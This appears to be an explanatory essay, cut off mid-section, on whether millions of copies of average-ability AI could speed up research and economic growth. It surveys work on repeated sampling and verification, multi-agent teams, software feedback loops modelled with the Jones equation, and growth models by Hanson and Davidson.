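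Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, rises with the number of attempts. According to *VerifiAgent* (2025), Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that coverage goes up by about the same amount each time the number of attempts is multiplied by a fixed factor. But someone still has to pick out the correct attempt.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that a small open model solved 52 percent of easy and medium geometry problems with a single answer, and produced at least one correct answer for 90 percent with 16 attempts. The additional attempts would be very useful to anyone who could recognise the correct answers. On a harder set of problems, going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share with at least one correct answer from 60.3 to 68.9 percent, but the system's trained checker, which had to choose one answer for each problem,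 improved only from 37.87 to 37.99 percent accuracy.

Voting doesn't solve this. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that a vote among many attempts settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose that 30 percent of a model's attempts at a problem give the right answer and 45 percent give the same wrong one. The right answer may win a vote among three attempts by luck, but the wrong one will almost certainly win among a thousand. The paper concludes that a vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts, after which more attempts add cost and can make the results worse.

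Some problems also have a success probability of zero. If a model can never solve 10 percent of a set of problems, coverage cannot exceed 90 percent, even with a million copies. It is hard to tell these problems from very difficult ones. A model that has failed at a problem 100 times might never solve it, or it might succeed once in a thousand attempts, in which case a million copies would solve it many times over. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that results from a fixed number of attempts per problem do not determine what would happen with more attempts, however many problems the test contains, without further assumptions about how difficulty varies. We therefore can't tell from existing experiments which research problems a million average minds would never solve.

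The value of additional attempts depends on how many resources checking takes and how reliable it is. A program can check a formal proof almost perfectly, but most checks are less reliable. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand is right, and that a checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of a thousand attempts, it accepts about 11, of which one is right. Out of a million, it accepts about 11,000, of which about 1,000 are right, so the chance that an accepted answer is right is still only one in eleven. *VerifiAgent* cites a 2024 analysis by Stroebl and colleagues, which similarly concludes that imperfect checkers cause diminishing returns, especially if they accept many wrong answers.

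Better checking uses computing power that could have gone to more attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of the best split between the two when a language model does the checking. On that estimate, a hundred times the computing power is best used to generate about 14 times as many solutions and check each about 6 times as often. A large part of an AI workforce might therefore review the work of the rest, as people in large organisations do.

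*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that repeated attempts by weak models can make a good answer increasingly likely to appear, but that choosing it takes separate information about quality. Long projects are harder to check than single answers, because a test of the finished product may not help in choosing between two half-finished ones. Large numbers of copies should therefore be much more useful for making training cheaper than for deciding which research programme to follow for two years.

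### Teams of copies

Copies can also divide a problem between them or discuss it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* with AI agents, which work through a task step by step and use tools such as a web browser. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software engineering and planning in a game. They tested 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave the single agent and the teams the same tools, instructions and amount of computing power.

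The results varied widely with the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On planning, where each step depends on the previous ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Teams generally stopped helping on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. By Kim and colleagues' measure, agents that worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work before combining it.

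Kim and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to communication. A single agent has everything it has read and done in one place, while members of a team have to summarise what they know in messages, which uses up tokens and leaves things out. The 45 percent threshold is only a tendency, since their statistical model accounts for less than 40 percent of the variation in results. Because they held computing power fixed, each member of a team had less of it than the single agent. This is the right comparison for a company deciding how to use a limited number of chips, but it doesn't rule out that a company with chips to spare would benefit from a larger team.

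In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Tran and Kiela also held computing power fixed, this time on questions that require combining several facts. They compared a single agent with five team designs, using three families of models and giving the agent and each team the same number of thinking tokens. The single agent did as well as the teams or better, except when Tran and Kiela made it harder for the agent to use the information it had. *PACE* (2026) breaks down these results by budget. With only 100 thinking tokens, teams that debated the answer were 7.7 percentage points ahead, but this budget was so small that it cut off the reasoning of both the teams and the single agent. The single agent was ahead by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

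Larger teams can even do worse than smaller ones. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance first rises and then falls as identical agents join a team. In subjects such as formal logic, the accuracy of one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, fell by 27.45 percent between one agent and eight. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, presumably because each agent has to read everything the others write. A team of a million would be unworkable if everyone talked to everyone, and companies of people avoid that arrangement for the same reason.

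Identical copies have the further problem that they make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula from survey statistics. If *N* agents give answers with a correlation of ρ (rho) between any two of them, they are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. When ρ is 0.5, 30 agents are worth 1.9 independent ones, and a million agents are worth 2. As long as ρ stays the same, the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

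Bertalanič and Fortuna ran up to 30 copies of a model on multiple-choice questions and mathematical word problems, and showed the copies one another's answers over several rounds. By the end, the answers from 30 copies were about as diverse as those from 1.2 independent agents on the multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on the word problems. The copies improved about as much on the word problems when the other agents' answers were replaced with answers to unrelated questions. The benefit therefore seems to come from reconsidering the problem, which each copy could have done alone. Of the changes the researchers tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the limit on diversity. They mostly used small models, and the answers from copies of a larger model may differ in more useful ways.

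All these experiments put several agents on one fairly short task. A company with a million copies would mostly give them different tasks, so it would matter much less that they would all give the same answer to any one task. Shared errors would still be a danger, because if every copy has the same mistaken belief about how training works, they will all build on it, and the copies that review the work will probably approve it.

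### A million average minds

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing thinking system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. By the first two definitions, AI of average ability could become superintelligent without any single copy getting smarter.

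A million copies would not be enough to count as a collective superintelligence, however, because they would have to surpass human civilisation, which has about ten million researchers by Forethought's count. Even the 4.2 million full-time workers in the illustration are fewer than that. If their number grew fivefold a year, they would outnumber human researchers within a year, but numbers alone might not be enough.

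Bostrom's example of a collective superintelligence is a planet like Earth with a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, hundreds of thousands of them would be alive there at the same time, and science would advance extremely fast. A million copies of one average mind would include nobody of that ability. Large populations are also inventive in large part because their members differ, and copies of one mind don't. A company could train its copies differently or use models from several developers, but if they were all of average ability, the group would still lack the exceptional people in Bostrom's example.

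Hutter also doubts that numbers can replace ability. If extra computing power only adds more minds, the intelligence of each one stays bounded. The society may produce more inventions per year, and as a kind of super-organism it might undergo an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't think an explosion follows from having more minds. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but nobody knows whether intelligence keeps rising as colonies grow. He also sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more people take part.

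If superintelligence means greatly exceeding the best human minds in virtually all fields, then a million average minds are not a superintelligence, and a billion might not be either. They would easily outdo any person, and most organisations, at work that can be split into checkable parts, such as trying every plausible way to speed up a training program. They would probably do worse than a single first-rate physicist at finding a new theory of gravity. AI research involves both kinds of work, but much of it is closer to speeding up a training program.

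## How a software feedback loop could run at fixed intelligence

AI workers that can speed up training code can also reduce the computing power needed to run their own software. Their company can then run more copies on the same chips, and the larger workforce can look for further efficiency gains. Whether the research keeps getting faster depends on how quickly those gains become harder to find.

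### A workforce that pays for its own growth

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a toy model in which AI workers need less and less computing power to run but never become more productive individually. The model begins with one AI that can do every task in AI software research and writes one paper a month. The first two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs.

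Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs 6 papers, which two AIs write in 3 months, and the third needs 18, which four AIs write in 4.5 months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second needs 3 papers and takes 1.5 months, and the third needs 4.5 papers and takes a little over 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so any number of doublings fit into 8 months, and in theory the workforce becomes infinite at that point.

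Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The loop speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the previous one, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime.

The model assumes that its AIs can do research from the start. It also assumes that workers of this ability can find every later improvement given enough time, which is a strong assumption.

### The Jones equation with AI workers

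Economists usually describe research with an equation instead of a count of papers. A standard one comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

For AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, meaning here the number of workers that a given amount of computing power can run, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, δ (delta) is a constant for how productive researchers are, and λ is the exponent for duplicated work. β (beta), the new quantity, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

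Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β, so growth slows for any β above zero. Jones attributed steady economic growth to a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

When AI does all the research, nobody has to wait for the population to grow. The amount of labour is the computing power *C* multiplied by efficiency, so *L* = *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes

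d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β).

Now each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. The extra workers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, while the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, growth is about 7 percent faster after every doubling. If β is 0.6 instead, growth is about 7 percent slower. This is a special case of the condition *a* + *b* × *c* > 1 from Cunningham and colleagues, with the number of workers in place of narrow capabilities.

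If λ is greater than β, the exponent on *A* is greater than 1, and *A* becomes infinite in finite time. The model then has a mathematical singularity, even though the chips and the ability of each worker stay the same.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a "labour explosion" and points out that it isn't a model of an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because at any point the workers could also try to make AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. People who use such models usually think the curve could fit well over a large range, perhaps many orders of magnitude, before something stops the growth.

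### How much the exponent matters

Suppose efficiency starts out growing at a rate of 1.1 a year, enough to triple it in a year if the rate stays the same. Efficiency in pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, has recently improved about this fast, according to a 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The table shows how many years various gains in efficiency, which are also gains in the number of workers, would then take under the equation.

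| Gain in efficiency | Exponent 0.9 | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 9.0 years | 6.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 1 million-fold | 27.1 years | 12.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 1 billion-fold | 63.1 years | 18.8 years | 7.9 years |
| Infinite | never | never | 9.1 years |

At an exponent of 1.1, the last row comes little more than a year after the billion-fold gain. At 0.9, efficiency keeps rising, but each further gain takes much longer. The difference is smaller in the first row, where a company turning a million AI workers into a billion on the same chips waits only twice as long with a loop that slows down as with one that speeds up.

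Over this range, the initial growth rate can matter more than the exponent. All the times in the table are inversely proportional to it. If a large AI workforce made that rate ten times higher, even the slowing loop would reach the 1,000-fold gain in about 11 months. At λ = 0.5, this tenfold increase would take 100 times the research labour.

### Estimates from past research

Eth and Davidson try to work out from past research whether such a loop would speed up. They use *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles once. In the Jones equation, this *r* corresponds to λ divided by β. Ord uses the same letter for a different quantity, the exponent on *A*.

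*r* and the exponent both equal 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether the loop speeds up. Otherwise, they can differ widely. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is 4, β is 0.125 and the exponent is 1.375. With the starting rate in the table, a 1,000-fold gain then takes about 2.2 years, whereas mistakenly using 4 as the exponent would give less than four months.

The most relevant evidence is on image recognition. Epoch AI compared the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of people publishing on the subject, and its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software its central estimates were:

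- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints
- 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) needs
- 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem

For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 percent a year. The result is about 4, which they advise readers to treat with particular skepticism.

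They then raise these figures because developers also improve models after the main training, and because models gain new abilities as well as efficiency. Each of these might double *r*, so their best guess becomes about 1 to 4. But all the past gains came while the computing power available to researchers was growing every year, so they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. They put the probability of an accelerating software loop at 30 to 60 percent, if AI can do all of AI research and people don't prevent the loop.

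For AI of fixed ability, the correction for new abilities has to be removed. Removing a full factor of two would leave a range of 0.25 to 1, and the loop would slow down at almost every value in that range. Both the calculation and its inputs are rough, but the case for a loop that runs on efficiency alone is clearly weaker than the 30 to 60 percent estimate implies.

Another difficulty is that Epoch's image-recognition figure measures training efficiency, while only reducing the computing power needed to run a model adds workers of the same ability. In image recognition, at least, the two improved together. OpenAI found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running. Eth and Davidson expect roughly the same of language models.

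A fizzle can also be fast. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings give a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year. They very tentatively compare this with a year of progress in leading AI systems at the time, from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

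### The length of each turn

The Jones equation treats research as continuous, as though every small saving immediately produced extra workers. In practice, someone has to find the saving, test it, perhaps train a new model, and install it before the extra workers can start. The time this loop takes to run once is called the generation time, and Ord shows that it determines whether a mathematical singularity is possible.

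If every turn of the loop takes three months, only 40 turns fit into a decade. Each adds a finite number of workers, so the workforce stays finite, even if each turn multiplies it by more than the last. A singularity requires infinitely many turns in a finite time, so the lengths of successive turns must add up to a finite total. The gains must also add up to infinity, but one extra worker per turn would meet that much weaker requirement.

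Ord retells an example that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

In Solomonoff's calculation, the computers become infinitely fast after four years. He was writing about faster chips, but the arithmetic is the same for software that makes its own workers faster, and no one becomes more intelligent in either case. The total time can be finite even if each turn takes more than half as long as the one before. For example, if the later turns take a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on of the time of the first, all the turns together take about 1.6 times as long as the first. But the singularity never comes if they take a half, a third, a quarter and so on, because the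 total then grows without limit.

Solomonoff's series also loses its singularity if turns have a minimum length. If no turn can take less than three months, the turns take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, and then 3 months each. After four years the computers run at 32 times their original speed, and a year later at 512 times. Speed continues to rise 16-fold every year. With a minimum of one year, the computers are 8 times as fast after four years, and their speed only doubles each year from then on.

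Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time for each round of improvement. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months and a new chipmaking method can take decades. The quickest loops would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same. He therefore thinks progress could plausibly accelerate at first, as machines replaced work done at human speed, then settle into very fast exponential growth before levelling off near some limit.

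Accelerating growth does not by itself show that a singularity is coming, because growth can speed up forever without the workforce ever becoming infinite. This would be true even if the monthly growth rate rose by 10 percentage points each month, from 10 percent in the first month to 120 percent in the twelfth, which would multiply the workforce about 310 times in a year. The distinction matters little for a singularity in von Neumann's sense, because human affairs could hardly continue as before if the number of skilled workers grew 16-fold every year.

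The most obvious limit on how quickly software can improve is the time it takes to train a new model, which can be several months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use better algorithms to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the last, any number of runs can be completed within 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, they can be completed within 8 months. In one of their examples, developers use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency partly to finish in a third of the time and partly to make the model larger.

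A laboratory that only wanted cheaper AI workers of the same ability wouldn't need a larger model, so it could use the whole efficiency gain to cut training time from two months to two days. Some changes to the code that runs a model need no new training. In either case, the laboratory would still have to check that the new version works as well as the old one, and testing it on a month-long project may take much of a month.

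Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much this delay matters. He divides the strength of the feedback by how quickly further progress gets harder, and calls the result the recursive reproduction number. If it is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow with each development cycle, but by at most this factor, however much research is done. With a value of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, they can grow at most 2.25-fold a year.

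The threshold in this model need not fall at any particular level of AI ability. More chips or more researchers speed up progress, but in the simplest version they don't affect whether it is self-amplifying. So a laboratory could progress very fast without a self-amplifying loop, or it could have a loop that had just become self-amplifying but was still too slow to notice.

### Harder ideas and shrinking gains

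Thorstad argues against the claim that a period of accelerating growth in intelligence would leave machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. A labour explosion is closer to these economic claims, so only some of his objections apply to it.

One objection that doesn't apply to a labour explosion is that computing power brings diminishing returns in capability. A survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly warns that AI progress would be slow if steady gains in capability required exponentially more effective computing power. A labour explosion doesn't need gains in capability, because doubling the software's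 efficiency doubles the number of AI workers that the same hardware can run, even if each worker is no more capable.

The objection that ideas become harder to find applies directly here. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish are the ones that are hard to catch. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researchers, so artificial researchers will face it too.

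Ideas do get harder to find as research advances, and the Jones equation includes this effect as β. But in a labour explosion, each discovery makes it possible to run more AI researchers. Progress can still speed up if their number grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty.

In one of his own examples, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. The industry therefore needed roughly eighteen times the research effort, or a little over four doublings. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson give similar figures for hardware, about 5 and 7 depending on the period and type of chip, but say these may be too high. Research productivity can thus fall steeply while *r* is far above 1. However, much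 of the extra effort in semiconductors was spending on more expensive experiments, and a larger AI workforce would not supply that money.

Thorstad's point about sustained growth is harder to answer. World population grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and in a famous 1960 model it reached infinity in 2026. For a long time, more people produced more ideas and better technology supported more people, in a loop that resembled a labour explosion. Then birth rates fell and growth slowed. A company that can run twice as many useful workers at the same cost has a good reason to do so, so the link from greater capacity to more workers is less likely to fail in the same way. But other links could fail, and a good fit to past growth is weak evidence about the next thousandfold increase. Ord partly agrees, saying that without strong assumptions about the shape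 of the curve, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion.

Gains might also shrink because efficiency has a ceiling, which the Jones equation can't represent. In that equation each improvement is harder than the last, but enough workers can always double efficiency again. Walsh suggests otherwise when he remarks that algorithms often reach a level of performance that no adjustment can improve. If gains shrink toward a ceiling, a laboratory that starts with 100 workers might add 50 in the first turn and then half as many in each turn as in the one before. It would never have more than 200 workers, however short the turns were.

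There has to be some ceiling, because a fixed set of chips can't run infinitely many workers, but people disagree about how high it is. The 700-fold saving since 2019 in training a model to GPT-2's level doesn't look like a series of gains that halve each time, but it is weak evidence about how much more can be saved.

Eth and Davidson compare AI with the human brain, which by common estimates performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. The most powerful AI systems of early 2025 took almost a hundred times as many to train, so training could become much more efficient. But the comparison covers only training, and nobody knows whether better software could make existing chips as efficient as a brain. If software improvements can cut the computation each AI worker needs by at most a hundredfold, the same chips can run 100 million workers instead of a million, and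 the loop stops there unless someone finds a different method with a higher limit.

### Chips for experiments

AI laboratories use most of their research computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public product. If an AI workforce doubles while the number of chips stays fixed, the laboratory gains no chips for experiments, and the AI workers run on chips that could have been used for them.

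If the number of experiments limits progress and that number is fixed, extra workers add nothing. The exponent on *A* falls to 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate of *A* declines over time. If a tenfold gain in efficiency also cuts the compute each experiment needs by a factor of ten, the number of experiments grows as fast as the workforce, and the exponent can be 1 + λ − β again.

Eth and Davidson think experiments would come to need much less computing power. They also expect AI workers to waste fewer experiments, by finding mistakes in a design before running it and stopping a run once the important result is in. Laboratories can sometimes learn about a large model from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Researchers could also do more work that needs few chips, such as improving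 the tools around a model.

They note that if models keep growing, researchers may need ever larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. This wouldn't happen in a loop at fixed intelligence, because a laboratory that wants the same ability for less computing power can test models that need less of it over time. In this respect, the fixed-intelligence loop is easier to sustain than an ordinary intelligence explosion.

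Other evidence is less favourable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which estimates that pretraining efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. A laboratory that cuts computing power while keeping ability fixed moves towards the smaller scales, where progress has been slower. Researchers may also have made the easy improvements that each new generation of hardware allowed, and with fixed hardware they would soon run out of them.

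Whether the loop could run would depend mainly on how far extra research labour can make up for scarce experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

### Spurts that stall

Even with plenty of experiments, AI might be able to improve only part of the process. The loop would then produce one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Thorstad raises the same kind of bottleneck as an objection to the singularity.

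Such a spurt fades gradually because each further improvement adds less to the workforce. Suppose the workers' software has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, a 1 percent gain in that stage makes the whole about 0.5 percent more efficient. Once the stage is ten times as efficient, it uses only an eleventh of the computing power the software still needs, and a 1 percent gain adds about 0.09 percent.

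The laboratory could respond by moving everyone to the neglected stage. Eth and Davidson make a similar point about human researchers. Once AI did 95 percent of tasks, the researchers could concentrate on the remaining 5 percent, which would then get 20 times as much human effort as before. But this helps only if more effort leads to progress on those tasks.

At fixed intelligence, the feedback loop might stall. In an ordinary intelligence explosion, a later AI may succeed at a task that defeated its predecessors, but in a labour explosion the AI workers become more numerous without becoming more capable. If a neglected part of the work needs an idea that none of them could have, a thousand times as many workers will probably not find it either, and the loop will stall until someone else does.

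A human expert could find a better design for the neglected stage. The AI workers could then test variations of it, make it cheaper and use the savings to run more copies of themselves. Growth would speed up again until they reached the next part they couldn't improve. Progress would therefore come in bursts, and the time between them would depend mostly on how quickly a fairly small number of people had new ideas.

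## How an economy of copyable workers could accelerate

A company whose AI workers have run out of software improvements to make can still have them do jobs that customers pay for. It can spend the income on more chips and more workers, who then earn more income. This loop needs no new ideas about AI, so workers of ordinary ability could keep it going. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* makes this case, arguing that machine intelligence "on a human level, if not higher" would be enough for a revolutionary speed-up in economic growth.

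### Buying labour with output

In a standard growth model, output depends on technology, capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and labour:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6.

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. People can save part of the output and turn it into more capital, but not into more labour, because the number of workers depends on births. Doubling the capital alone raises output by only 32 percent but doubles the cost of replacing worn-out machines, so growth eventually stops unless technology improves.

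If AI and robots can do ordinary jobs, an economy can use its output to add labour as well as capital. Doubling both doubles output, so growth no longer has to stop. Robots matter because much ordinary work is physical, and software alone can't do it.

Suppose a robot worker and its equipment cost *c* and produce *y* a year after running costs. The owners reinvest a share *s* of what the workers produce, and a share *d* of the workers wears out each year. The workforce then grows each year by

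*s* × *y*/*c* − *d*.

If a worker costs $100,000 and produces $50,000 a year, the owners reinvest half of that, and 10 percent of workers wear out each year, the workforce grows 15 percent a year and doubles in about five years. If the price of a worker falls to $50,000, growth rises to 40 percent. If the price stays at $100,000 but the owners reinvest only a quarter, growth is an ordinary 2.5 percent.

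The loop can be slow if people prefer to spend the proceeds. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) distinguishes a slow mode of growth, in which people's preference for consuming now limits investment, from a fast mode, in which only the world's total wealth limits it. A robot that returns 40 percent a year after accounting for wear would give its owner a good reason to reinvest more than a quarter of the proceeds.

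Even the 40 percent growth in this example is steady. It speeds up only if workers keep getting cheaper or more productive as their number rises, for instance because factories become more efficient with experience or some workers do useful research.

### Hanson's eighteen months

Later in 1998, Hanson put machine workers into a fuller model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. These workers could be computer simulations of particular people's brains, which he calls uploads. An accurate enough upload could do any mental task the original person could and, with a good robot body, the physical tasks too. Yudkowsky contrasts this economy of brain emulations with an intelligence explosion.

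Hanson's production equation is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ.

*M* is ordinary computers, which make human workers more productive, and *K* is all other capital. Labour *L* is human workers plus machine workers. At first machine workers cost too much, so nobody builds any. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until these workers earn the same return as ordinary computers.

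He sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves 1 percent a year, the human population grows 1.5 percent, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of about 34.7 percent a year. Without machine workers, the model gives steady growth of

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent a year,

so output doubles every 16 years. With them, labour no longer depends on the human population, and its weight of 0.25 moves to computers:

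(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent a year.

Output then doubles every 18 months. The top of the fraction rises because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and the bottom shrinks because investors can reproduce more of the inputs, so that each increase in output funds a larger further increase.

Almost all of the speed-up comes from falling computer prices. If they halved every four years instead of two, the same formula would give growth of about 25 percent a year. If they stopped falling, it would give 4.3 percent, the same as before the machines arrived. Hanson takes the price fall as given, but somebody has to design the cheaper computers. His model therefore doesn't require any machine worker to be a genius, though the price fall it assumes may depend on very good engineers.

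Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves with production experience. In this version, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. The results are far too sensitive to this weight to support a forecast, and Hanson prefers the first version because he wants conservative estimates. But even the first version isn't conservative about time, because its new machines appear instantly and never wear out.

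Extrapolating past growth doesn't settle when such a change would come. In Hanson's essay, historical trends pointed to a fast mode in roughly another century and a half. His longer paper, written a few months later, cites a projection of historical trends whose median has the economy moving to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. The world economy had not come close to that doubling time by late 2026, though Hanson had warned that the projection was very uncertain.

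### Software, chip designs and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat making computers cheaper and more plentiful as part of the feedback. They describe three feedback loops and estimate how likely each is to speed up by itself once AI has taken over the work.

| Loop | Work done by AI | Main delay | Chance of speeding up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
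| Software | Better algorithms, data and ways of using a trained model | About 3 months to train a leading model, much less for later adjustments | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print enough chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running factories, with robots | Years to build a chip factory | About 80% |

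They put the chance at about 75 percent for the first two loops together and about 90 percent for all three. These estimates are their own judgements, based partly on data about past research, and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

The slowest loop is also the one they consider most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots makes each doubling faster than the last. Software research lacks this advantage because new ideas get harder to find from the beginning.

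Ordinary adults can learn many of the jobs in chip production, such as driving trucks and building walls. Average AI is less suited to chip design, which relies on specialised knowledge that researchers pass on to apprentices and offers little training data. A weak form of this loop already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips power better tools for designing chips. Human engineers have used such tools for decades without setting off an explosion, perhaps because better chips did not also increase the number of engineers.

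A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but replacing the existing stock takes longer. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that it would take about a year to produce as many chips as already exist, based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every 12 months.

The two chip loops would work even if the software never improved, because more computing power can run more copies of the same AI. The three researchers estimate that chip production could increase computing power about 100,000-fold before reaching physical limits, even without collecting solar energy in space. If the AI's ability and efficiency stayed the same, that would mean about 100,000 times as many AI workers, provided there were enough robots for the physical jobs.

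### A singularity in six years

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines research and production in one economic model. In the model, progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in all of them, but ideas get harder to find. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

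In one simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. The model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that whether growth explodes in their model depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each technology sector, and what share of tasks AI does in each sector. If AI does the same share everywhere, the threshold for explosive growth is only 13 percent of tasks. Automating 8 percent would double steady growth. A task in hardware research counts about ten times as much towards the threshold as one in producing final goods, because extra research on chips has historically brought such large gains.

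The six-year simulation requires AI that can do all of software research, which takes more than average human ability. The 13 percent threshold is closer to the case of average-ability AI, since the 13 percent could presumably include many of the easier tasks. But if the feedback is only slightly stronger than it has to be, output may take many decades to reach infinity.

Both results also depend on how the model combines tasks. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which more of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI does 20 percent of equally important tasks and the amount of AI work rises a million-fold, while people do the other tasks as before. Output then rises about 16-fold, and more AI work would raise it further without limit. A restaurant with one cook would not see such gains from adding dishwashers, because the cook limits how many meals it can serve.

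Past automation is also hard to reconcile with such a low threshold, because machines have taken over a great deal of work since the industrial revolution without causing explosive growth. The model may still be right about what AI would do, but it has not yet been tested directly. Cunningham and colleagues list estimating their acceleration condition with economic feedback included as future work.

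### Tasks that AI can't do

Economists call a task a weak link if a shortage of it holds back everything else, as a neglected stage of training does in a growth spurt. The table shows how far weak links could limit a whole economy. It assumes that tasks are equally important, that AI does its share of them in unlimited amounts, and that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, is 0.5. (In a Cobb-Douglas function it is 1.)

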